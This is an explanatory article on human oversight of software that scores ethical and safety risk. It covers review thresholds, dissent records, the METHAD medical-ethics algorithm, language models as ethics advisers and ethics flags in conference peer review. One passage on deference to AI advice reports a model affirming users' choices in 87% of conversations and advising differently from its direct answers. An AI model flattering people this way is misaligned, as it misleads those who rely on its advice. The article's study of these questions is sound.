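# Human review and recorded dissent when software scores ethics and risk

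## How a score, a review trigger and a reviewer fit together

In human review of automated scores, software rates a case for ethical or safety risk and a person decides what to do about it. The case may be someone's conduct, a new product, a research paper or a family that a neighbour has reported to a child-welfare office. Organisations use the software because they have more cases than their staff can read, and they keep a person in the process to guard against its mistakes.

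The strength of that safeguard varies a great deal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes human oversight to mean that at least one person monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) also warns that adding a person does not by itself produce better decisions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that test, how well oversight works depends largely on which cases reach the reviewer, what the reviewer may do with them, and what record is kept when the reviewer disagrees.

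### One case from start to finish

A hypothetical ride-hailing company receives 100,000 written reports from passengers in a year. Most are about rude drivers and wrong turns, but a few describe a driver who is likely to hurt somebody. Late one Friday, a passenger writes that the driver kept nodding off and drifted across the lane twice.

The report goes first to a *scorer*, software that gives a case a number, rank, label or flag for ethical or safety risk. This one reads the message, the trip data and the driver's history and returns 0.03, an estimated 3% chance of serious harm. The company requires a person to look at anything scoring 0.01 or more. This is a *review trigger*, a rule an organisation sets in advance that sends a case to a person. The 0.01 is its *threshold*, the score above or below which the trigger fires.

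The *reviewer* is the person who examines the scored case and may approve, reject, revise or escalate it. In this case, the screen shows a warning letter as the recommended action next to the score. The reviewer phones the passenger, looks at the GPS trace and suspends the driver instead. A reviewer's decision that departs from the recommended action, as this one does, is called an *override*.

On Saturday a manager who is short of drivers lifts the suspension. The reviewer thinks this is dangerous and writes down why, and the manager writes a reply. If the company keeps the exchange, it has a *dissent record*, a written statement of who disagreed with a score or decision, why, and what the answer was. The US nuclear regulator and NASA both have formal procedures for producing these records.

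The case also needs an *audit trail*, a record of its inputs, score, scorer version, people, times, reasons and outcome. The version matters because companies update their scorers, and a 0.03 from March may not mean the same as a 0.03 from June. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest estimates the share of views that goes to content that breaks its rules. For each daily run, the system stores the sampled items, their labels, and the versions of the model, prompt and policy used, so staff can trace a sudden jump in the estimate to particular items.

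*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes logging the reviewer's action, the time, a reason code and any later correction. The paper is purely theoretical and concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the scheme also applies to software that scores ethics and risk. It lets an organisation count the machine errors its reviewers corrected, the machine errors they accepted, the correct outputs they needlessly changed and the unclear cases they escalated. The organisation needs to know how many errors its reviewers accept to tell whether the review has any effect.

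### What sends a case to a person

A high score is the obvious reason to involve a person. There are others, and each lets different cases through.

| Trigger | At the ride-hailing company | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| High score | The report scores 0.01 or more | Serious reports that the scorer rates low |
| Low confidence | The message mixes two languages and the scorer's estimate is shaky | Confident mistakes |
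| Disagreement between scorers | One model rates the text harmless, another rates the GPS trace dangerous | Mistakes that both models make |
| Named subject | The passenger is a child | Serious cases outside the named group |
| Complaint or appeal | The driver contests a suspension, or the passenger writes again | People who never learn of the decision or never complain |
| Random sample | Staff reread a few closed reports, drawn by lot | Almost everything, if serious cases are rare |

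Low confidence and high risk are easy to confuse. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests how safely AI agents behave over long tasks. Automated judges help to grade the runs, and human reviewers step in when a judge's confidence falls below a threshold. When an organisation can do only a fixed number of reviews, the mathematics in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) favours reviewing the cases whose estimated probability is closest to 0.5, which the software is most likely to get wrong.

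That result assumes that the reviewer never makes mistakes. A rule centred on 0.5 suits work in which a missed case does about as much harm as a false alarm. It would not suit the ride-hailing company, because the drowsy driver's report needs attention even though the software estimates a 97% chance that nothing terrible will happen.

Software does not reliably refer the cases it handles badly to a person. EDPS points out that a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed unless its designers have built in an explicit step for referral. Its example is a benefit claim in which the income records conflict with the income the claimant declared.

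A conflict like that can trigger a review. In Lonkar's constructed example, a model misreads an outgoing payroll payment of 480,000 as incoming. A separate check finds that the running balance no longer adds up, the case goes to a reviewer, and nothing posts to the accounts until the reviewer has resolved it. The check catches the error because it does not depend on the model's reading of the payment's direction. Two scorers trained on the same data would be more likely to share the mistake.

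A named-subject trigger sends a case to a reviewer whatever its score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes designs in which a person approves each decision above a set value or for a vulnerable population, while other decisions are monitored more loosely. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, asks organisations to define points at which an AI agent needs human approval, such as before a high-stakes or irreversible action. If the ride-hailing company sends every report about a child to a person, even a report that the scorer underrates will be reviewed, provided that something in the file shows the passenger is a child.

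Complaints and appeals bring in what the organisation's own files lack, but they usually come after the decision has taken effect, and only from people who know enough to object. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in a 2022 judgment on air-passenger screening, in which national units run booking data against databases and preset criteria. As EDPB's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) recounts, a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, so as to decide whether to go to court. (EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities.)

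### What the reviewer can do

A reviewer can approve the recommended action, which lets it go ahead, or reject it, which stops it. Revising means changing the action or its conditions, for instance by suspending the driver only until a medical check. Escalating means passing the case to someone with more authority or better knowledge. Reviewers can also escalate to report a recurring problem. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist who overrides a diagnostic tool's errors also reports them to the people who can redesign or retrain it. Recording dissent matters most to a reviewer who has been overruled, because the file may otherwise show only the view that prevailed.

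A reviewer can have any of these powers on paper but not in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but according to the EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Reviewers may also hold back because they fear the consequences for themselves if they override the software and it turns out to have been right. Under 2026 draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, as summarised by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, a reviewer needs real authority, an understanding of the basis for the output, and the ability to challenge or override it.

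A score's role also depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. A score *advises* when nothing follows from it until a person acts, and *decides by default* when its recommendation takes effect unless someone intervenes. EU law makes air-passenger matches advisory. A person must examine every automated match individually, and the screening unit may not pass a match on to other authorities if that review produces no reasonable suspicion. By contrast, the fraud controls in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) use two thresholds. The software approves every transaction at or below the lower threshold and blocks every transaction at or above the upper one, so a person sees only those in between.

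The ride-hailing company uses both arrangements. A report that scores 0.03 waits for a reviewer, but one that scores 0.005 closes automatically, based on the score alone. The company could still truthfully say that a person decides every flagged report.

A score can also determine the outcome of a case that a person has signed. *Rubber-stamping* means approving a machine's output without examining the case independently. *Automation bias*, which is subtler, is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. Experimenters have found it even in experienced radiologists.

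Agreement rates alone don't show whether reviewers are exercising their own judgment. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Careful officers would also agree 95% of the time with a tool that was right 95% of the time, so one would need to know what the officers did when the tool was wrong. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

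### Where to put the threshold

If the company reviewed every report, it would spend a lot of money on wrong turns, so it has to decide how risky a report must be before a person reviews it. Let p be the probability of serious harm, h the cost of that harm, r the cost of a review, and d the chance that the reviewer catches and prevents the harm.

Without a review, the expected cost of a report is p × h. With one, the company pays r, and the harm still occurs whenever the reviewer fails to prevent it, so the expected cost is r + p × (1 − d) × h. Review is the cheaper course when

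r + p × (1 − d) × h < p × h

which simplifies to

p × d × h > r

The threshold is therefore p = r/(d × h). With r = $50, d = 0.5 and h = $10,000, the threshold is 50/5,000, or 1%, which is how the company set its threshold of 0.01. For the drowsy driver at 3%, a $50 review prevents an expected $150 of harm.

Lonkar proves a closely related rule, which uses the error rate that remains after review instead of d, and concludes that no single threshold suits cases with different stakes, review costs and reviewers. Lonkar also shows that in some cases review isn't worthwhile at any level of risk. In the ride-hailing example, this happens when d is below 0.005, because the threshold then exceeds 100%. A reviewer who approves everything without checking wastes $50 per review. At d = 0.1 the threshold is 5%, and under the formula the company would close the drowsy driver's report unread. Following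 the formula literally means reviewing less when reviewing is poor, but the company might do better to fix whatever makes it poor.

The formula needs a p that behaves like a probability. A score of 80 out of 100 can be read as an 80% chance only after someone has checked the outcomes of past cases with that score. The formula also treats d as a constant. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as referrals pile up. In that model, a lower threshold refers more cases and makes the reviewer less reliable on each one, so the best threshold depends on the workload.

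A company also cannot assume that d is high just because its reviewers have real discretion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence that people discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones. An organisation can measure part of d by slipping known serious cases into the queue. Airports do something similar when they project fictional threats onto X-ray images to see whether the screener reacts.

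The product p × d × h leaves out some costs entirely, such as the income a harmless driver loses when a reviewer wrongly suspends them.

The largest difficulty is setting h. The company could work out part of the $10,000 from medical bills and compensation payments. The rest depends on how much it thinks a passenger's injury or death should count, and on whether it includes the passenger's losses or only its own. Pricing an injury or death is an ethical judgement, though it looks like any other input in a spreadsheet. The threshold is 10% if h is $1,000 and 0.01% if h is $1 million. Lonkar would have organisations estimate such values or set them through a documented policy process. They would use money only where evidence supports the figures, and ranked classes of severity otherwise. Ranking avoids a spurious dollar amount, but someone still has to decide which harms go in the top class.

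### Why most flags are false

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 reports are serious, and the scorer flags 90% of the serious reports and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Serious | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flags are correct, about 4%, so the reviewer reads some 22 harmless reports for every serious one. The scorer classifies about 98% of all reports correctly, but a program that labelled every report harmless would be correct about 99.9% of the time. The base rate, the share of serious cases among all reports, is so low that even a small error rate among the harmless cases produces far more false flags than true ones. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that staff may start to ignore true alarms after too many false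 ones.

The same arithmetic applies to real systems. In EU air-passenger screening, automated analysis wrongly identified five out of every six people it flagged, according to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by the digital-rights campaign group EDRi. The article attributes the figure to the European Commission's own impact assessment, which the Court of Justice recalled in its judgment. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues calculate that where 0.1% of content breaks a rule, the same base rate as in the ride-hailing example, even a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a twentieth of the ride-hailing scorer's, makes about half of all detections false.

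The ten serious reports in the middle row are *false negatives*, serious cases that the scorer did not flag. If a high score is the only trigger, nobody sees them. The company's largest loss is among the 90 serious reports that do reach a reviewer, because a reviewer with d = 0.5 prevents the harm in only 45 of them. Flagging all 100 would prevent only five more harms, since the same reviewer would fail in half of the extra ten, while raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 would prevent nine more.

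### Checking the reports nobody flagged

To learn about the ten serious reports that the software closed, the company has to read closed reports. If it draws 3,000 of the 97,912 at random, it should expect to find 0.3 serious ones. The chance of finding none is about 73%, even if the staff recognise every serious report they read. At $50 per report, the check costs $150,000, more than the $104,400 that the company spends on reviewing all the flagged reports.

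A clean result would also tempt the company to conclude too much, because finding no errors does not rule out risk. By Lonkar's formula, the company would need about 2,995 independent checks without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. After 3,000 clean reports, it could say only that the unflagged pile contains fewer than about 98 serious cases, when the true number is ten. Several reports about the same driver would not count as independent, which would weaken the assurance further.

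Random checks are still useful because they do not depend on the scorer being right. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but a very imprecise one when errors are rare. EDPS raises a further drawback for the people affected. Sampling reviews decisions that have already taken effect, and it does not help anyone whose case is not selected.

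A sample from just under the threshold can find far more serious reports than a random sample. If the score carries any information about risk, the serious reports it missed should mostly be near the top of the unflagged pile. Suppose six of the ten are among the 3,000 highest-scoring unflagged reports. Reading those 3,000 would find six serious cases, while reading a random 3,000 would find 0.3 on average.

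Banks do this when they monitor transactions for money laundering, and call it below-the-line testing. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) reviewed how banks there set their alerts, and its *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) lists testing above and below the line among the common methods. One bank in the review gives every alert a further risk score. Staff read the high-risk alerts, and the software closes the low-risk ones. Staff then check a sample of the closed alerts and track the percentage that the software closed wrongly.

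American bank examiners also test transactions below the line that triggers a review. BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) notes that regulators have taken enforcement action against institutions that let staffing levels drive the results. Institutions are tempted to do this because each serious case found below the line is a reason to lower it and hire more reviewers.

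This kind of sample cannot find cases that the scorer has badly misjudged. A polite message from a frightened passenger, written in a language the software handles poorly, may score 0.0001 and rank at the very bottom. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues address this by giving items with higher risk scores and more views a better chance of selection, while leaving every item some chance. They then weight each sampled item to correct for the unequal chances of selection. The score affects only which items enter the sample and never counts as the verdict on them. For the same number of labels, the method found between 6 and 11 times as many violations as a sample weighted by views alone.

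Once the company finds missed cases, it still has to decide what to do about them. Six serious reports in 3,000 is a rate of 0.2%, well under the 1% threshold, so by the company's formula the 3,000 were not worth reading. If the company reads what happened to the six passengers and lowers the threshold to include reports like theirs, it is setting h at $50,000 or more.

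## METHAD, an algorithm that rated medical interventions on ethical grounds

METHAD, the "Medical Ethics Advisor", scored medical interventions on ethical grounds. Such scores are harder to check than the ride-hailing company's, which can eventually be compared with what happened to its passengers. Nothing that happens to a patient afterwards settles whether the doctors were right to treat. Meier, Hein and colleagues built METHAD at the Technical University of Munich and tried it on textbook cases, not on patients. Their 2022 paper, *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, presents it as a proof of concept. METHAD was meant to handle many dilemmas, whereas a program from 2006 had dealt only with competent patients who refuse beneficial treatment.

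### Turning principles into inputs

Many hospitals have a clinical ethics committee, which advises staff who are unsure what they ought to do. METHAD's developers wanted to reproduce the recommendations such committees typically give. They started from principlism, an approach Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Under this approach, doctors weigh four principles: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), respect for the patient's autonomy, and justice.

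A user describes each case with 20 inputs. For beneficence, these include how much the intervention would lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, and how likely that is. The inputs for non-maleficence cover the possible harms, their likelihood and the patient's willingness to risk them. A slider shows whether the patient cares more about length or quality of life.

For autonomy, the user rates the patient's capacity to decide on a four-step scale and states whether the patient is of age. If the patient lacks capacity, the user enters any advance directive (instructions the patient wrote earlier) and states how well it fits the situation, or enters a surrogate's view and states how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows what the patient wants, the recommendation should be based only on benefit and harm.

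The developers left justice out of METHAD because theories of fair distribution conflict, health systems follow different ones, and the team did not want to build one country's approach into the software. Users have to decide without METHAD whether a treatment costs too much.

### From inputs to a score

The inputs feed a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for a concept, such as autonomy, and each connection has a positive or negative weight. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. At each step, the software multiplies the values feeding into a node by the weights of their connections, adds the results, and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. It repeats this until the values settle, then reads the score from an output node. A score of 0 means strong opposition to the intervention and 1 means strong support. The developers counted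 0.5 or more as approval, but this cut-off does not send any case to a reviewer.

In one of the paper's cases, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment. The score first rises sharply because the benefit would be enormous and the risks minimal. It then falls as the patient's capacity to decide takes effect, and METHAD finally recommends against the intervention.

A simplified version with invented weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the benefit node has a value of 0.9 and a weight of +3. The first total is 2.7, which a common S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns into a score of 0.94. The refusal reaches the output a step later because it first passes through the autonomy node. If it arrives with a value of 0.95 and a weight of −5, the total drops to 2.7 − 4.75 = −2.05 and the score to 0.11. With a weight of −2 instead of −5, the total would be 0.8 and the score 0.69, a recommendation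 to treat a competent patient by force, so the ethical judgment depends mostly on the choice of weights.

The developers set the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights, keeps the sets whose scores come closest to the ethicists' answers, and combines and randomly alters them over many generations. The answers covered 69 cases from published collections. Where a book gave no preferred solution, the institute's own ethicists supplied the answer by predicting what a committee would most likely decide.

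METHAD initially did badly on refusals by competent patients, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. Its scores for treating these patients against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. Many training cases had paired large benefits and mild side effects with treatment, and the algorithm had not learned that a refusal can outweigh both. The developers added variations in which autonomy was the deciding factor, a sensible repair that they could make only because they already knew which answer they wanted.

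### How often it matched the ethicists

To test METHAD, the developers fitted it to two thirds of the cases and used it to score the remaining third. They used three different splits and fitted ten models for each. METHAD's ratings agreed with the ethicists' 92% of the time on the cases used for fitting and 75% of the time on unseen cases, where agreement varied widely by type of case.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
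|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |
| All | 69 | 75% |

Each test set held about 23 cases, so 75% means roughly 17 matches and 6 misses. The mental-health figure is based on three cases, too few to support a firm conclusion.

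Agreement is also a crude measure, because a score of 0.55 counts as a match when the ethicists' answer was 1.0, while a score of 0.45 counts as a miss when their answer was 0.6. The average gap between score and answer on unseen cases was 0.23.

Meier and colleagues see an advantage in reporting a number instead of a yes or no, because scores near the middle indicate borderline cases that may need more scrutiny. With errors of this size, though, even a middle band that covered only the average error would run from 0.27 to 0.73. A doctor could easily take a score of 0.7 as firm support when the ethicists would have said no.

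### Whether the score has any authority

If METHAD had matched the ethicists every time, it would be an excellent predictor of what committees recommend, but it would also reproduce any blind spot the committees shared. Meier and colleagues accept that committee decisions are not morally objective.

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, argues for three reasons that the output of an AI system can never justify an ethical claim by itself. Facts about what people have judged right do not determine which moral framework a machine should adopt, so a person has to choose one. Machine-learning theorems show that no method can generalise from data without prior assumptions about which patterns matter, and in ethics those assumptions are value judgements. Applying an abstract norm to a particular situation also takes judgement that belongs to the people involved.

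METHAD supports the first two parts of Rivelli's argument, since people chose principlism, left out justice and picked the cases. The third part is less convincing as a claim about ability, because METHAD applied its weights to new cases and matched the ethicists in most of them. Rivelli's stronger point is that only a person can assert an argument and answer for it, even if a language model can display one. A person must therefore take responsibility for the decision, but the score could still be useful as evidence, because a doctor who learns that committees have usually decided otherwise has a reason to reconsider.

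Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, start from what hospital staff need. One of the two authors had advised, as a clinical ethicist, on a 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth and began refusing his antiretroviral drugs during a hospital stay. His refusal distressed the nurses, and so did the thought of forcing the drugs on him. The ethicist explained that forcing a single life-saving dose on a patient can be right, but that in this case staff would have to use force twice a day, indefinitely, and the long-term benefit depended on his cooperation anyway. The team could take that explanation to his family and to colleagues.

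A program like METHAD might have reached the same recommendation. Staff could have looked up the weights and seen that autonomy outweighed health, but they would not have learned why. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining a football result by saying that the winners scored more. None of the inputs that Meier and colleagues describe covers how often staff would have to use force, so the calculation might have left out the fact that decided the case.

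If a hospital asked a language model to write the missing explanation, the reasons it gave might not be the ones that produced the rating. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean to fit in a round of golf, then searches online for respectable reasons to give the patient. Those reasons may be good in general, but they did not produce the recommendation.

They also pose a dilemma about whether staff must follow the software. If staff may ignore it, they will follow it only when they already agree, so consulting it wastes time. If they must follow it, nobody can stop a bad recommendation. Paying ethicists to check each recommendation would remove the main reason for buying the software, which is to save money on ethicists. Staff may also ignore a human ethicist, but the ethicist gives reasons they have to answer and can learn details that no input form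 has room for.

A score with no authority over the outcome could still change which cases get a second look. For example, a hospital could call in an ethicist only when the score and the clinical team disagree. METHAD is probably too inaccurate for this, however. At 75% agreement, it would flag about a quarter of the decisions of a team that always did what the ethicists would have done.

Critics also dispute the principles themselves. *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) contrasts METHAD with a rival, the ADC model, which assesses the agent, the deed and the consequences. A commentary by Maya Sabatello, listed on PhilArchive, objects that METHAD leaves out disability ethics. The omission matters for the inputs as well as the weights. Meier and colleagues note that people without a disability often underestimate the quality of life of those who have one,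 and if staff enter such an underestimate, the score will reflect it.

METHAD's developers, Meier and colleagues, expect ethical advisory systems to support human judgement for the foreseeable future, and they want people to be able to override or appeal a recommendation. They did not ask for the authority that these critics would deny the system. They suggest using METHAD to train medical students and aspiring ethicists. Most of the objections have little force for that use, because students can learn a lot from disputing a score of 0.7 and no patient's care depends on the outcome.

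METHAD could also give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases not important or controversial enough for a committee. This suggested use is riskier because no ethicist would see the score. The paper also discusses a future in which such software might replace human decisions in some settings, such as emergencies with more moral choices than people can handle.

Rivelli would let AI propose options but have a group of people decide without it. The group would compare several proposals, write its own argument for the one it chose, and record every reason and any dissent under the name of the person responsible. These rules are meant to stop a committee from rubber-stamping the software's proposal and passing it off as a human decision, which Rivelli calls "authority laundering". They should help, though Rivelli offers no test of them, and a committee can always write a good argument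 for an option it chose because the software suggested it. A single score like METHAD's is a poor fit for this procedure because it encourages a yes-or-no decision rather than a comparison of proposals.

### Language models as ethics advisers

Since METHAD, much of the research has turned to language models, which take a case described in ordinary words and return a verdict with reasons. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 invented dilemmas, three times each, and asked whether to go ahead with a proposed action. Pairs of models gave the same answer 79% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

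Much of the variation came from Llama-3-8B, a small, older model that answered yes 17% of the time, while the other four ranged from 39% to 44%. Llama-3-8B gave the same answer in all three runs of every case, so repeating a question does not reveal that a model's ethical judgments are unusual. Asking a model how confident it is does not reveal this either. The models' median confidence in their own answers ranged from 0.75 to 0.95, but these figures can't be read as probabilities of being right because the researchers had set no correct answers. The scenarios had a median length of 18 words, far less than an ethicist would hear about a real patient, and all five models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

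Researchers can check for errors where written rules exist. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) tested eight models on 986 questions drawn from Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics and found rates of unsafe or misleading advice as high as 29.91%. The test measured compliance with one country's rules, which is narrower than good ethical judgement.

Language models' answers also take account of justice, the principle that METHAD omitted. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), their answers put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient. The researchers say they can't tell whether this is sound clinical ethics, and plan to put the same cases to human ethicists. A hospital that consulted such a model would be taking a position on how to weigh justice against patient benefit, perhaps without noticing.

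### Whether people defer to moral advice from AI

The philosophical objections matter more in practice if people are open to moral advice from machines. Many say they would rather have a human adviser, but this preference weakens when they read the advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) randomly assigned 642 people to three groups, using dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Among those who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% of choices favoured a human expert over an AI. The share was 53.2% in the group that read Appiah's and GPT-4's advice with the sources labelled, and 46.3% in the group that read both without labels.

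Part of the drop may come from the change of question, because the first group said whom they would want to ask and the others said which advice was more useful. In a pilot study, a small panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time without knowing the sources, which is not statistically different from an even split.

People also sometimes choose an adviser that disagrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and offered each of them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Participants were less willing to use an AI that had a larger role. For new, hypothetical tasks, they turned down all three advisers in 12%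 of choices when the AI would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them.

People can like an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Across the whole experiment, which had 572 participants including the human advisers, people rated the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations did not differ statistically significantly: £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

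People may have had little advice to defer to, because the AI affirmed what they were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly to make the donation decision, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation its suggestions averaged £36.70. This is a problem for audits like that of Mitsuyama and colleagues, because a model may answer a fixed question differently from how it advises a doctor who has already hinted at a preference.

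In a 2023 experiment by Krügel and colleagues, people tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated its influence on them. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), which recounts that result, reports a harder test, in which the advice went against prevailing moral views. In that study, 165 people in Russia answered a series of dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others. A control group answered alone. The rest first heard the contrary answers, either from six actors posing as participants or from a supposed AI, which was really a set of recordings. The AI gave either a bare answer or an answer with a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

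The researchers measured influence with an index on which a lower score means more conformity. Answers without reasons had the least influence, scoring 1.56. Answers with reasons scored 1.23, which was not significantly different from the human majority's 1.12. Each group had about 40 people, which may have been too few to detect a real difference between those two. The index is also confusing because its reference answers come from the control group, whose views the advice was supposed to contradict.

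If the result holds up, a bare score like METHAD's may sway people less than the same verdict with a paragraph of reasons. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar effect with medical facts. Physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but 35% of the time when it had one. If a hospital had a language model write explanations for METHAD's scores, staff could therefore become more likely to follow the scores, even though, as with the obstetrician, the explanations played no part in producing them.

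## AI screening and ethics flags in the review of research papers

METHAD answered ethical questions with a number and no reasons. Computer science conferences, which publish much of their field's leading research, mostly rely on human reviewers instead of scoring software. A reviewer who is uneasy about the ethics of a paper says so on a form, explains why, and leaves the question to other people. The pressure to add software comes from the volume of submissions, which at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Some researchers now want language models to do the first sorting.

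### From a reviewer's flag to the chairs' decision

In 2021 the security conference IEEE S&P accepted a paper whose authors had deliberately submitted vulnerable code to the Linux project without consent. After the outcry, IEEE S&P and another security conference, USENIX Security, set up research ethics committees. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a committee works, based partly on interviews with people who have chaired one.

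Several reviewers read each paper, mainly for its technical quality. A reviewer who sees an ethical problem flags the paper on the review form. The flag triggers a review by one or two members of the ethics committee, who put questions to the authors and recommend what to do. The programme chairs, who run the selection, then decide.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, divides the work similarly. According to its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), these reviewers suggest ways to reduce harm, while only the main programme committee accepts or rejects papers. The committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation, and in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

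Ethics reviewers can read only a small share of submitted papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML had 56 ethics reviewers in 2026. If each read five papers, the most that NeurIPS asks of its own ethics reviewers, they would cover 280, about 1% of submissions.

The committee normally sees a paper only if a reviewer flags it. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees worried that technically minded reviewers overlook ethics, and one suggested that the committee also read a random sample of papers. The worry is reasonable. For *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) read the full review histories of 25 flagged papers and found that for most of them, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern. If each of four reviewers had an independent 25% chance of noticing a problem,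 all four would miss it 32% of the time.

### A tick, a severity level or a number

Hantke and colleagues interviewed ten senior researchers, who had all chaired a programme, a track or an ethics committee, and ten junior researchers, mostly doctoral students. Each person rated statements about what a review form should contain, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Item on the review form | Average rating |
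|---|---|
| Written explanation for the committee | 4.55 |
| Written explanation for the authors | 4.35 |
| Mandatory ethics fields | 4.30 |
| Yes-or-no flag | 3.65 |
| Severity level, such as minor or severe | 3.45 |
| Ready-made categories for the committee | 3.35 |
| Numeric score | 2.55 |

The flag's lead over the severity level means little, because it would disappear if four of the 20 people had rated severity one step higher. Supporters of severity levels said the levels help chairs decide which papers to look at first. Others replied that a paper either raises a concern or doesn't. The numeric score did much worse, because interviewees thought it added little to a severity level. The difference between a 6 and a 7 in research ethics is hard to define.

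Three interviewees opposed any scores because they believed scores make reviewers think less about ethics. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. A reviewer who picks a number may feel finished without having worked out who could be harmed and how, which writing a sentence would require. Interviewees on both sides agreed that any rating needs a written justification. But they were a small group who may care more about ethics than most of their colleagues, and the researchers had told them to ignore feasibility. Writing reasons takes time, and reviewers have little of it.

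Written reasons also create a record, which some people don't want. When Hantke and colleagues proposed publishing summaries of ethics discussions, one senior interviewee hesitated over cases in which researchers had knowingly broken the law in a minor way. Conferences have occasionally accepted a disputed paper and printed a statement about its ethics on the first page, but interviewees pointed out that the authors' own copies circulate online without the statement.

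### What a flag changes

ICLR, a third large AI conference, publishes its reviews even for rejected papers, so outsiders can follow what happens after a flag. Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 flagged submissions, and the annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Authors withdrew or ICLR rejected 1,857 of them, and the researchers traced 446 to a later public version.

In 217 of the 446, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they described the work. Only 76, or 17%, showed a change in methods or procedures, such as removing identifying details from data or obtaining consent.

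Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions once the paper was rejected. The next conference appoints new reviewers, who don't know about the flag and may not notice the problem themselves. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees had seen one top conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

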